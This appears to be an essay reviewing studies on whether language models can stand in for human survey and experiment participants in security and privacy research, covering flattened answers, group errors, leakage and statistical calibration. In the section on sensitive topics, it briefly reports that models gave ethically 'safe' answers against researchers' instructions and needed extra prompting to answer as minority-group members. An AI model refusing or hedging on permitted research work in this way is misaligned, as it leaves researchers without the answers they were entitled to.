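*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares free-text answers from 3,200 people with answers from four models playing people with the same identities. The models' answers were less varied on nearly every measure. A set of 100 responses from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five categories used to sort the answers.

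Wang and colleagues attribute the narrow range of simulated answers to a training objective that rewards a model for producing likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that met this objective perfectly would give rare answers as often as people do. Later training to make models more helpful and less offensive probably narrows the range further, and Wang and colleagues suspect it is why the two GPT models' answers were especially uniform. Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. At 1.4, GPT-4 produced nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

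A newer model had similar trouble with questions that allow several answers. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, a study for the survey company Verasight, Morris and Leff (2026) had GPT-5.2 answer as each of 2,000 American adults who had taken a survey. Of 77 options on "select all that apply" questions, the model never chose 24. Real respondents had chosen four of those 24 more than 30% of the time, including one they chose 40% of the time. Security surveys often use this format, for example to ask which risky things people have done with their passwords, so a simulated version could miss a common habit entirely.

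These are opinion surveys, but Li and colleagues' simulated participants gave similarly clustered answers about shredding documents. The hyper-accuracy distortion makes the careless minority even harder to simulate.

That minority matters most when an attacker needs only one victim. If each employee has a probability *p* of entering a password on a fake login page, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* employees does so is

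1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of 50 employees has a 4% chance of falling for a fake page, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If a simulation puts each employee's chance at 0.1%, the chance that at least one does appears to be 5%. The simulation would be wrong about only four people in a hundred, yet the company might decide that it doesn't need physical security keys, which would protect an employee who falls for the page.

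### New and little-polled questions

Verasight's most elaborate test gave simulation its best chance of matching real respondents. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) drew 1,000 adults from American census data and used about 15,000 real interviews to predict each adult's party, ideology, past vote, view of the economy and news habits. The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 how likely each person was to give each answer to 16 political questions, and compared the totals with those from real respondents.

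| Question | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate to support for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The first two errors are close to the error expected from repeating a poll of 1,000 people. Pollsters have published thousands of results on these questions, and party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variation in people's answers. GPT-5.4 had no information about the American operation in Venezuela, which took place after its training. Increasing the simulated sample from 500 to 5,000 people only reduced the average error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

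Simulated answers were less accurate on subjects outside politics. In Morris and Leff's survey, the average error on single-answer questions was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. Some of the largest errors were on questions about personal experience, such as an error of 30 points on whether the respondent had received inadequate medical care.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in these results, but elections offer an independent check. Its *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic and real polls with the results of 14 races. Synthetic polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, and averages of real polls missed it by 6.4 (both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses). The gap is modest and comes from only 14 races.

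Most security and privacy questions are more like those at the bottom of the table than those at the top. Few people have been polled on whether an AI agent may read their email, and party loyalty probably predicts little about their answers. If 42% of users would accept such access by default, a simulation that was 12.8 points too high would report a majority of about 55%, which a company could cite as support for turning the access on for everyone. Events can also make a simulation outdated. A model trained before a widely reported breach would still simulate customers who had never heard of it.

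### Differences between groups

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, published a comparison of digital twins with high-quality polls. Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (chapter "How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion").

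Verasight's twins instead understated the differences between political parties. Morris and colleagues found that simulated Republicans were not conservative enough, simulated Democrats were not liberal enough, and both groups' answers were too close to an even split. The average error was 11.7 points for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats, compared with 6.6 for the public as a whole. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total. For example, if 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group accept a data request, a simulation that gives 65% and 35% gets the overall 50% right but halves the gap between the groups.

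The way researchers collect answers can make a simulation exaggerate or understate a group's view. Suppose 70% of a group would accept the request. If a model plays each member separately and always picks the most likely answer, all of them accept. If it instead gives each member a cautious 60% chance of accepting, the group total is 60%. Morris and colleagues asked for probabilities, as in the second case. They also predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, so some simulated people may have received combinations that made the parties look less distinct.

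Reliability also depends on the survey topic. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys on seven topics, including technology use. The models shrank or exaggerated differences between groups, depending on the topic, and rarely reproduced which groups differed most. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in their attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. Religion and ethnic origin are also among the most sensitive facts in a respondent's record, so a survey company that puts them in a prompt exposes private information for little gain in accuracy on these comparisons.

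Pew and Verasight can therefore both be right, and no single correction, such as halving every simulated gap, would work. Ratto found that simply giving every group the survey's average answer did better than the simulations. That method needs a human survey, but not one large enough to measure each group.

A bank might simulate customers of different ages to decide who should see extra fraud warnings. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic detail at a time and found that the models' answers changed every time, sometimes where people showed no matching difference. If the model made older customers seem more gullible than they are, the bank could direct its warnings at them and leave younger victims with fewer. None of these studies measured susceptibility to fraud, so the likely direction of the error is unknown.

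Demographic personas can also make the overall result worse. Prolific, which recruits survey participants, compared simulated answers with those of 996 Americans. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that simulating individuals from demographic personas tripled the error in the distribution of answers, compared with asking the model for an overall estimate. Prolific, like Verasight, earns money from human research, but its finding is consistent with Ratto's.

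### Groups as outsiders see them

A simulation can also give the answers that outsiders imagine a group would give. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking members of a group to answer as themselves and other people to answer as if they belonged to it. They then checked which set the models' answers resembled more, using six measures and four models, for 24 comparisons per identity.

When the question was what life in America is like for someone with a given identity, the simulated answers were often significantly closer to the outsiders' version. This happened in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border fully. The tendency to match outsiders' answers did not appear when the task was to judge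 whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

Wang and colleagues reason that writers rarely state their own identity, so a text that mentions a blind person is often written by someone who isn't blind. Simulated White participants may be affected for a related reason, since White people seldom mention their own race but other people do mention it. Using a typical name instead of an identity label made simulated Black men and women more like real ones in most tests, but no name signals that a person is blind.

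The models in this study date from 2023, but Wang and colleagues expect the problem to last as long as developers train models mainly on web text that rarely identifies its authors. Ratto found in December 2026 that current models were less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. These results are consistent with the prediction but do not test it directly, because the study did not compare the models' answers with outsiders' imitations.

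Unreliable simulated answers could easily affect a decision about login codes for blind customers. Simulated customers might talk mostly about not being able to see the code. Someone who uses a screen reader every day might be more concerned that the code will expire before the software finishes reading the page, or that other passengers on a train will hear the code read aloud.

### Small changes in wording

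Simulated answers can be unreliable when a small change in wording, sometimes a single word, changes what a question means. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports notable gaps between people's answers and models' answers to questions changed in this way. The gaps remained even for CENTAUR, an existing model trained specifically on responses from psychology experiments. One likely reason is that a model tends to treat similar texts alike, even when the small difference between them changes the meaning.

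Many privacy settings have different effects but differ by only one or two words, such as "delete from this device" and "delete from all devices", or "share with friends" and "share with friends of friends". If simulated users responded to both labels in much the same way, a designer could conclude that the wording didn't matter and pick the shorter one. Some customers could then still have copies of files they thought they had erased.

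Simulated participants can also react too strongly to text that people barely read. Chrome's simpler warning text hardly changed how many real users turned back, but in Li and colleagues' sign-up test, adding a link to a privacy policy reversed what most simulated participants did. A simulation that overreacts to some words and underreacts to others is a poor way to choose between two drafts of a warning. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking a model against human responses for every new application.

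### Sensitive topics

Cui and colleagues reproduced significantly fewer findings when the experiment concerned race, gender or ethics. According to Tsinghua University, the models tended to choose ethically "safe" answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms, because developers train models to avoid offending people. Morris and Leff encountered the same safeguards and had to add instructions to get GPT-5.2 to answer as members of minority groups.

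This evidence comes from general psychology and polling, but security also involves embarrassing or forbidden behaviour. People share passwords, take customer lists to a new job and look through a partner's phone. A company might simulate its staff to see whether they would report clicking on a phishing link. If nearly all the simulated employees reported it immediately, the company could decide to rely on staff reports and spend less on detecting break-ins. But real employees who fear blame may say nothing, which would give the attacker more time inside the network.

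In the shoplifting test on SP-ABCBench, most simulated people kept the theft to themselves, so they do not always confess. Simulated people who give safe answers in one setting may not do so in another. Real employees may also hide what they did when surveyed, so anonymous surveys or records of actual incidents are better evidence here than simulated answers or interviews conducted by a manager.

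### Repeated runs and new model versions

Stable results over repeated runs do not show that a simulation matches human answers, although teams often take them as a sign that it works. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr gave people the same survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 simulated datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. Their research centre's summary, *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), reports how often the results held up from one wave to the next. The pass rate was 0.59 when a model produced many respondents from a single prompt, and 0.86 when it first created a varied set of personas and then expanded them into a larger sample, compared with 0.87 for the human samples. But average agreement between simulated and human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every set-up.

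Giarimpampa and colleagues' simulated security staff were also more consistent than accurate. If a privacy team ran its simulation ten times and got the same winning design each time, it would have good evidence that another run would give the same result, but very little evidence about how its customers would respond.

Results can also change when the developer updates the model. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) used a score that is positive when a model exaggerates differences between men and women and negative when it shrinks them. On abortion, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.42, the November version −0.77 and the January 2024 version −0.41. The prompt was the same each time, and all three results were statistically significant. Newer models may be steadier, though the two versions of GPT-5.6 in the marketplace study also disagreed.

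Newer models and richer prompts do not reliably make simulated answers more accurate. When Verasight added voting records and an extra question about attitudes to its prompts and used a newer model, its estimates for the congressional vote improved, but those for presidential approval got worse.

A company that surveyed simulated customers every quarter could mistake a model update for a change in public opinion. If concern about location tracking appeared to drop by ten points, the company might loosen its default privacy settings even though real customers' opinions had not changed. Running the same survey on the old model would reveal the mistake, if the developer still offered it.

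Even comparisons between simulated and human answers may become harder to trust. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that if researchers publish simulated answers as equivalent to human ones, developers may collect them as training data for later models. Survey records would then contain simulated answers labeled as human, and a model could score well by matching the output of earlier models.

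## What would make simulated answers valid evidence

Hullman argues in a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), that a simulation's good record on old questions is not enough to justify trusting its answer to a new one. Hullman and colleagues compare three strategies for addressing this. Validate-then-simulate uses human evidence from an earlier study, while simulate-then-validate uses human evidence from a later test. In statistical calibration, researchers put the same question to the model and to a sample of people, then use the human answers to correct the simulated ones.

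Validate-then-simulate needs the strongest assumptions, because it ends in a conclusion about a question that no real person has answered.

### Evidence from old studies

Researchers support validate-then-simulate by checking whether simulated effects point in the same direction as human ones, comparing the sizes of the effects, or asking readers whether they can tell simulated answers from real ones. Their conclusions often go well beyond what they tested. In one case that Hullman and colleagues cite, models behaved much like people in trust games, where a player decides how much money to hand to a partner. The researchers who ran that study argued that models could therefore be used to study human trust more broadly, but deciding whether to trust a new app with a contact list is very different from playing that game.

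Few of these tests use new material. Only one of the 53 comparisons between models and people that Anthis and colleagues collected tested predictions for new scenarios. Many of the old human results also come from small samples, and some would not replicate. If a result was a fluke, a model looks accurate when it reproduces that result and wrong when it gives the right answer.

Simulate-then-validate is safer because the final decision rests on data from people. It should also be compared with current practice, in which teams often pilot a design on a handful of people and pick a winner partly by luck. A simulation can produce thousands of answers, which removes most of the luck but adds the model's bias. That bias matters most when the real effect is small. In one project that Hullman and colleagues describe, simulations of social situations such as bargaining over a mug got the direction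 of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both misses were among the smaller effects. Useful security improvements can be very small. Facebook's best headline for its two-factor prompt gained roughly three extra clicks per thousand users.

Hullman and colleagues suggest that research groups publish how they used simulations to choose designs, along with the results of the human studies that followed. Other teams could then measure how well simulated rankings predict human results in their field.

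### Leakage

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, work out when researchers may substitute a model's output for a human measurement without correction. Most of their examples involve labelling texts, but they treat simulated participants as the same kind of problem. The first of their two conditions is that there must be no leakage. If a model was trained on the questions used to test it but not on the questions of interest, its test score will be too high.

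Ludwig and colleagues tested GPT-4o for leakage by giving it the first half of each description of 10,000 bills from the US Congress and asking it to write the rest. It completed 344 word for word, and still completed 330 when told to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction. With 10,000 financial headlines, the same kind of instruction raised exact completions from 60 to 73. So telling a model to disregard what it has learned does not reliably prevent leakage.

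Ludwig and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o correctly predicted whether bills passed the House of Representatives 91.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because only 7.4% of the bills passed, so predicting failure every time would have been right 92.6% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from other researchers they cite, who asked Llama 2 to predict business risks from company calls held in autumn 2019. It mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases. A model simulating Facebook users of 2017 could likewise draw on the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 and make them more suspicious of quiz apps than they were.

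Researchers can rule out leakage if they use a model with published weights and test it on material that appeared after the weights were published, or on documents that have never been public. A company's own unpublished experiments on login prompts would make a good test. But testing a closed model may cause leakage, since the developer might train later models on what users send. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that 263 benchmarks may have reached OpenAI this way.

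This creates a dilemma in many fields, because several studies have found that the largest commercial models imitate people best, but the developers of those models rarely disclose the training data. The problem may be smaller in security and privacy, where larger models did no better than smaller ones on Li and colleagues' benchmark. A team in this field might therefore lose little by choosing an open model.

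Random sampling is another way to measure a model's accuracy fairly. For the healthcare assistant, with its 120 questions about who may see which information for what purpose, a team could put a random 40 to people. It would use 20 of these to choose the best model and prompt, and the other 20 to measure accuracy. Because the questions were picked at random, the result is a fair estimate of the model's average accuracy over all 120, with a margin of error, even if the model has memorised some of them.

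This makes the comparison with a thermometer more defensible. Past agreement supports trust in the fifty-first reading if it belongs to the same defined set as the first fifty and the readings to check were chosen at random. But the team learns only an average, not which of the 80 untested answers are wrong. The average also doesn't apply to kinds of recipients that weren't in the original list, such as insurers.

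### Small errors that follow a group

The other condition is that the model's errors do not distort researchers' estimate. High accuracy does not ensure this, as a regression with one variable shows.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether customers over 60 accept a two-factor prompt less often than younger ones. Let *Y* be 1 if a customer accepts and 0 if not, and let *Z* be 1 for an older customer and 0 for a younger one:

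*Y* = β₀ + β₁*Z* + η

Here β₀ is the acceptance rate among younger customers, β₁ is the difference between older and younger ones, and η covers everything else. A simulated answer equals the human answer plus an error, ε. If the bank runs the regression on a large number of simulated answers, it gets this instead of β₁:

β₁ + Cov(*Z*, ε) / Var(*Z*)

The extra term equals the average error for older customers minus the average error for younger ones, so it is zero only if the average error is the same for both groups.

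Suppose half the customers are over 60, and 50% of the younger customers and 40% of the older ones would accept. The model predicts 47% and 43%. It is off by three points in each group, and its overall figure of 45% is correct. But the predicted gap between the groups is four points instead of ten. With errors of six points in the same directions, the predictions would be 44% and 46%, and older customers would appear more willing. Evidence from polls shows that simulation errors often differ between groups.

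In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), Egami and colleagues examined the same problem in document labelling. Hullman and colleagues cite an example with artificial data from Egami and colleagues' later paper, *Using Large Language Model Annotations for the Social Sciences* (2024). In that example, 90% of the model's labels were correct, but a regression that used them was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

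Even a small share of wrong labels can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose a model gets 10% of the "yes" answers and 10% of the "no" answers wrong at random. A group in which 60% say yes will then appear to have 58%, and one in which 40% say yes will appear to have 42%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, a loss of one fifth, even though the error rates are the same in both groups. The distortion can be worse when the errors depend on the group.

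Ludwig and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even if a model's errors are always small, they may correlate with the variable under study and bias the result. Only a model that reproduces the human measurement exactly is safe for every analysis a researcher might run.

They also show how much the choice of model and prompt can matter. Five OpenAI models, each with nine prompts, labelled financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news, and the researchers related the labels to later stock returns. The estimated relationship varied widely in size and sometimes changed direction. Without human labels, nobody could have known which of the 45 combinations to trust, and a researcher who wanted a particular result could have tried combinations until one produced it.

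Many decisions do not need an exact answer, however. If the bank knew that the model was never off by more than three points in either age group, a simulated gap of ten points would mean a real gap of at least four. That could justify a separate prompt for older customers. But the bank would need human answers from both groups to establish that three-point limit, and those answers would already give an estimate of the gap.

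In an experiment, errors in simulated answers cancel out if they are the same under both treatments. If simulated users had turned back at both the old and new Chrome warnings 20 percentage points too often, the simulation would still have shown the right improvement. Hullman and colleagues describe Perkowski's formal version of the requirement that errors be the same, called the treatment-invariant simulation assumption. This assumption often seems to fail in practice. When a model produces an effect that people do not show, as often happened in Cui and colleagues' experiments, its errors must have differed between the treatments.

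### When the treatment changes the person

Simulated experiments have a further problem, even when the persona is the same in every condition. In a real experiment, researchers randomly assign participants to versions, so both groups contain roughly the same mix of people and a difference in their behaviour can be attributed to the version. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that simulated experiments lose this benefit.

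A persona leaves most facts about a person open, and the model fills them in from everything in the prompt, including the experimental treatment. Suppose the persona is a 30-year-old man talking to an AI health coach. If the coach uses technical language, the model may answer as a serious athlete would. If the coach speaks in general terms, the model may answer as a less active man would. The two conversations then represent different people, even though they began with the same persona. With a human participant, the coach's vocabulary would not change how athletic he was when the conversation began.

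The same could happen with a login prompt. Imagine that 80% of technically minded users would accept two-factor login and 40% of other users would, whatever the wording. For a plainly worded prompt, the model writes answers as if a quarter of users were technically minded, and 50% accept. For a prompt that mentions "hardware keys", it writes answers as if half of them were, and 60% accept. The second prompt appears to be ten points better, though the wording had no effect on anyone. In the terms of Lin and colleagues:

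real effect = simulated effect − effect of the change in people

Depending on the direction of that change, the simulation can exaggerate a real effect, hide it or invent one.

Lin and colleagues tested for this by asking simulated people about facts that the treatment could not have changed. One experiment used a survey question on how much priority the government should give to reducing illegal immigration. The personas specified only age and sex. Before the question, each simulated person read a statement favouring either stricter border security or reform. In separate copies of the conversation, the researchers asked about race, citizenship, political party and ideology. In two other experiments, an AI assistant spoke favourably or unfavourably about a book or a film, and the researchers measured how likely the simulated person was to read or watch it.

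Total variation distance measures how much the simulated people changed between the two conditions. It is the share of answers that would have to move to make the conditions alike. If 40% of simulated people call themselves Democrats after one statement and 60% after the other, and the rest call themselves Republicans, the distance is 0.2. The distances were substantial for most of the six models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and versions of Gemma and Qwen.

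Some of that distance is noise. Each persona went through each condition 30 times, or only five times with Gemini. For a question with two equally common answers, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.10 with 30 repeats and 0.25 with five. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can never average zero. Some of their control questions are also questionable. They expected the priority given to terrorism to stay fixed, but a statement about national security might well lead a real person to raise it, so race and citizenship are better controls.

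They suspect that more capable models are more prone to the problem because they are better at inferring what kind of person would be in a given situation. The link with capability is unclear, however. The two smallest and oldest models changed very little in the film experiment, but one of them, Gemma 3 4B, changed more than any other model in the survey.

The remedy is to describe the simulated person in more detail. After each condition, the researchers ask the simulated person more questions, pick one condition's answers at random, and add them to the persona for both conditions. They then repeat the experiment with the longer persona. In the survey, the distance fell over successive rounds. It also fell for many of the models in the book and film experiments, but hardly changed for others, mainly GPT-OSS-20B.

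Adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the problem worse for several models in the survey, even though most personas contain details like these. Adding religion and questions closely related to the topic helped more. The simulated effects changed during the early rounds and then settled, which fits the idea that the original estimates had mixed up two populations.

A stable estimate may still be wrong, and the researchers did not compare theirs with a human experiment. Some of the added facts also nearly gave away the answer, such as whether the person believed that the country's borders were secure. Once the persona includes that opinion, the answer about illegal immigration may stabilize simply because the persona determines it, much as the simulated pharmacists' job descriptions determined their answers.

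Any team can easily run the diagnostic test. Before comparing two login prompts, it can ask the simulated users of each one about their jobs and whether anyone has ever broken into their accounts. If 10% report a past break-in under one prompt and 30% under the other, the team is comparing two different groups of people. Similar answers are less informative, because the groups might still differ in ways the team did not ask about.

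### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Calibration can work even when the model is inaccurate or biased. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) treat human answers as the standard and simulated ones as extra observations that may carry some information. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka similarly find simulation useful as an additional measurement within a real experiment, though they consider it an unreliable substitute for human participants.

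Suppose a company wants to know what share of its users would accept a prompt to turn on two-factor login. It shows the prompt to 400 randomly chosen users, and 52% accept. It also gives a model a persona for each of these 400 users and for each of 10,000 others who haven't seen the prompt, and has the model predict each user's response. The model predicts that 70% of the 400 and 72% of the 10,000 will accept. Among the 400, the correlation between predictions and real responses is 0.35.

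The calibrated estimate is:

estimate = human average − λ × (model's average for the same people − model's average for the others)

The weight λ determines how far the predictions can move the estimate. With *n* people and *N* further predictions, the most precise result comes from:

λ = *N* / (*n* + *N*) × Cov(*Y*, *f*) / Var(*f*)

*Y* stands for the human responses and *f* for the model's predictions. If both are simply yes or no, the standard deviations are 0.500 for the responses and 0.458 for the predictions, so the calculation is:

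λ = 10,000/10,400 × 0.35 × 0.500/0.458 ≈ 0.37

estimate = 52 − 0.37 × (70 − 72) ≈ 52.7%

The model's predictions suggest that the 400 users are two points less willing than users in general. Because these predictions are only loosely related to what people do, the formula adds only about a third of that difference to the human result.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 people alone | 52.0% | ±4.9 points |
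| 400 people and 10,000 predictions, λ = 0.37 | 52.7% | ±4.6 points |
| 400 people and 10,000 predictions, λ = 1 | 54.0% | ±5.4 points |
| 10,000 predictions alone | 72.0% | ±0.9 points |

The simulation alone has by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin does not account for the model's 18-point overestimate of acceptance among the people whose responses are known.

That 18-point error has no effect on the calibrated estimate, because the formula uses only the difference between the model's two averages. If the model had predicted 20% and 22% with the same correlation, the estimate would have been 52.8%. A calibrated study can therefore use a simulation to make the human result more precise, but not to overrule it.

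The third row shows why the weight matters. Setting λ to 1 means taking the simulated average and subtracting the model's measured error, as Egami and colleagues' method does in this simple case. The estimate is unbiased, but weak predictions make it less precise than an estimate from the 400 people alone. In this example, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.48 for full weight to improve precision.

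For an experiment, researchers calculate a calibrated average for each version and subtract one from the other. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that can give each version its own weight, in case the model predicts responses to one better than to the other. Calibrating each version also deals with the problem Lin and colleagues identified. The real participants were assigned at random, so if the model simulates a different kind of person under each version, its predictions become less useful but do not bias the result.

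### How much precision calibration adds

The gain is easiest to judge as an effective sample size, the number of people who alone would have given the same precision:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 − *r*²*N* / (*n* + *N*))

With 400 people, 10,000 predictions and a correlation *r* of 0.35, the effective sample size is about 453, so the 10,000 simulated users add as much information as 53 real ones. An unlimited number would add as much as 56. Making the simulation larger would therefore barely help, and only a higher correlation would help much.

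| Correlation between predictions and responses | Effective sample size for 400 people and 10,000 predictions |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 400 |
| 0.20 | 416 |
| 0.35 | 453 |
| 0.50 | 527 |
| 0.70 | 756 |
| 0.90 | 1,809 |

Van Loon and Kanopka describe the reduction in variance as modest for correlations above 0.3, substantial above 0.5 and large above 0.7. The digital twins tested on new questions fell well short of these levels. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.20 with people's answers, and the median in the twelve later experiments was about 0.03. At a correlation of 0.03, adding ten thousand twins to a study of 400 people would improve its precision by less than adding one more person would.

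Real applications have done somewhat better. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula above, a correlation of about 0.35 would produce that increase. Hullman and colleagues also cite a study of two large social surveys that used 100 human answers and gained up to 14%.

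The guide to van Loon and Kanopka's software shows much larger gains. With a budget of $5,000, at $5 per person and one cent per prediction, the program recommends collecting answers from 970 people and predictions for 7,500 others. The expected standard error is 0.0431, about what 1,900 people alone would give, compared with 0.0595 for 1,000 people alone. But the guide uses artificial data in which the predictions are the true answers plus some noise. The predictions therefore correlate with the answers at about 0.64 and 0.77, far higher than the correlations found with real models and real people.

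At the same prices, the company in the two-factor example would spend $2,104 on its mixed study, compared with $2,265 to recruit 453 people. The savings of about $160 would have to cover building the personas and a more complicated analysis. A 13% gain is more valuable when each participant is expensive or when a study needs tens of thousands of people to detect a small effect.

Calibration works better for labelling documents. Ludwig and colleagues repeatedly sampled 5,000 congressional bills and used human labels for 250 bills in each sample to correct a model's topic labels. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased and, on average, more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Their 95% intervals had roughly the right coverage. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

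The difference probably arises because the text of a bill contains its topic, whereas a short persona contains little of what determines whether someone accepts a login prompt. People are also inconsistent, as retests of survey participants showed. Hullman and colleagues expect better models and statistical methods to increase the gains, but they note that human unpredictability limits any method of prediction.

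### What calibration needs from people

The human sample has to represent the population that the company cares about. In the example, the company chose the 400 at random from all users. If it had used volunteers like those in the Portuguese permission study, most of whom were under 25, it would have corrected the model towards the behaviour of young people. Researchers can adjust for known differences such as age. Hullman and colleagues describe one method that stays valid if either the adjustment for who took part or the model of their answers is right, but it can fail if both are wrong.

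Egami and colleagues' approach explicitly requires each case to have a known chance, greater than zero, of receiving a human label. In a survey, that means everyone in the population must have some chance of being asked. A company that never approaches survivors of abuse cannot use calibration to learn how they would react to a location alert, however many other people it surveys. Small groups have a milder version of the same problem. If 12 of the 400 users are over 75, calibration at the same correlation would raise that group's effective size from 12 to about 14.

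The human data also have to measure the behavior the company wants to predict. If the company had asked the 400 people whether they would accept the prompt, instead of showing it to them and recording what they did, calibration would give a slightly more precise estimate of what people say they would do. Because of the privacy paradox, the share who actually turn on two-factor login could be quite different.

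Calibration also does not guarantee a better answer in any particular study. The software guide includes an artificial experiment with 200 participants in which the true effect of a message is 0.30. The human data alone give an estimate of 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.76. One of the calibrated methods gives 0.18, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.37. The calibrated estimate is closer to the truth and its interval is narrower, but the interval includes zero. A team that acted only on statistically significant results would have adopted the message based on the human data alone but wrongly rejected it after calibration.

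Hullman and colleagues question whether researchers need the model at all, since the human answers required to estimate its errors reliably may be enough on their own. In the two-factor example, the simulation moved the estimate by less than one point and narrowed the margin by about a third of a point, changes too small to affect most decisions.

The correction also applies only to the question that people answered. If the company rewrites the prompt, its 400 responses still concern the old wording. It could have the model predict responses to the new version and subtract the same 18 points, but this would assume that the model's error had stayed the same. This would be validate-then-simulate again, and the company could test that assumption only by showing the new prompt to real users.

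## High stakes, and what to do when a simulation contradicts a human study

A calibrated study cannot overrule its own human sample, but one team's simulation may contradict a human study run by another team at the same company. Suppose the company with the two-factor prompt has 10 million accounts and knows only the overall result of each study. Of 400 randomly chosen users, 52% accepted the prompt, while 72% of 10,000 simulated users did. The company will keep two-factor login optional if at least 60% of users would turn it on, and otherwise require it for everyone.

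Keeping the second step optional would mean overruling the human study. If the company does so and the true figure is 52%, 4.8 million accounts will have no second step, 2 million more than the company forecast.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

Li and colleagues warn against relying on simulations in high-stakes decisions but do not define the term. A usable definition needs features that a team can check before release. Five of them separate the three decisions that have run through the discussion so far:

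| | Text of a browser warning | Default app permission | Optional two-factor login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely loss for one person | Stolen password or money | Exposed location, contacts or messages | Stolen account and everything in it |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Partly | No, once an app has copied the data | Partly |
| How many people could it reach? | Everyone who sees the warning | Every user, plus the people in their contact lists | 10 million account holders |
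| Do those harmed make the decision? | No, though they choose whether to click | No | No, though they choose whether to enrol |
| Would the company notice the error? | Within days, if it counts clicks | Probably not | Low enrolment within days, stolen accounts later |

The permission default is the worst of the three because changing it later does not get back data that apps have already copied, and an app that takes too much data appears to work normally.

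The warning text is less risky than its subject suggests, at least if the company counts how many users turn back. If it doesn't, it could show a bad warning for years without noticing.

The time an error lasts matters as much as the number of people it reaches:

expected harm = people exposed × monthly risk × loss per case × months until correction

If attackers take over one unprotected account in a thousand each month, the 2 million extra accounts mean 2,000 thefts in the first month and 24,000 in a year. A decision is high-stakes if an error could do someone serious harm that nobody can undo, or do lesser harm to many people before anyone notices. A company that doesn't suffer the loss itself has less reason to look for the error. The two-factor decision is high-stakes because nobody can restore the privacy of messages once a thief has read them.

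### Flaws in human studies

The best case for overruling a human study is that its margin of error accounts only for chance in who took part, and the study could be wrong in other ways. In the two-factor study, sample size is unlikely to explain the disagreement with the simulation. If 60% of all users would accept the prompt, fewer than one in a thousand random samples of 400 would show 52% or less. A critic therefore has to argue that the study is biased, as human studies often are.

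Some participants do not try to answer truthfully. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 American adults who had signed up online to take polls for rewards. One in ten claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% claimed to use Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented. 18% said yes to at least one of four such trap questions. A commercial screening service flagged nearly half the sample.

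Bogus respondents tend to say yes and to pick answers near the top of a list. When Pew reversed the order of the answers, the top option gained an average of 7 percentage points. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut this to 3 points. But screening did not always make estimates more accurate. The unscreened sample had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied in the 2024 election, which Trump won by about two points. After screening with trap questions, Harris led by 3 points, and after commercial screening by 6. Bogus respondents had disproportionately claimed to have voted for the winner, which had offset a surplus of Harris voters among genuine respondents.

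Pew also tried keeping only people it could find in voter records. This made the data worse, because about half the sample, most of whom were genuine, declined to give a name and address. The same check would be especially damaging in a privacy study, since it would remove many of the people who guard their personal details.

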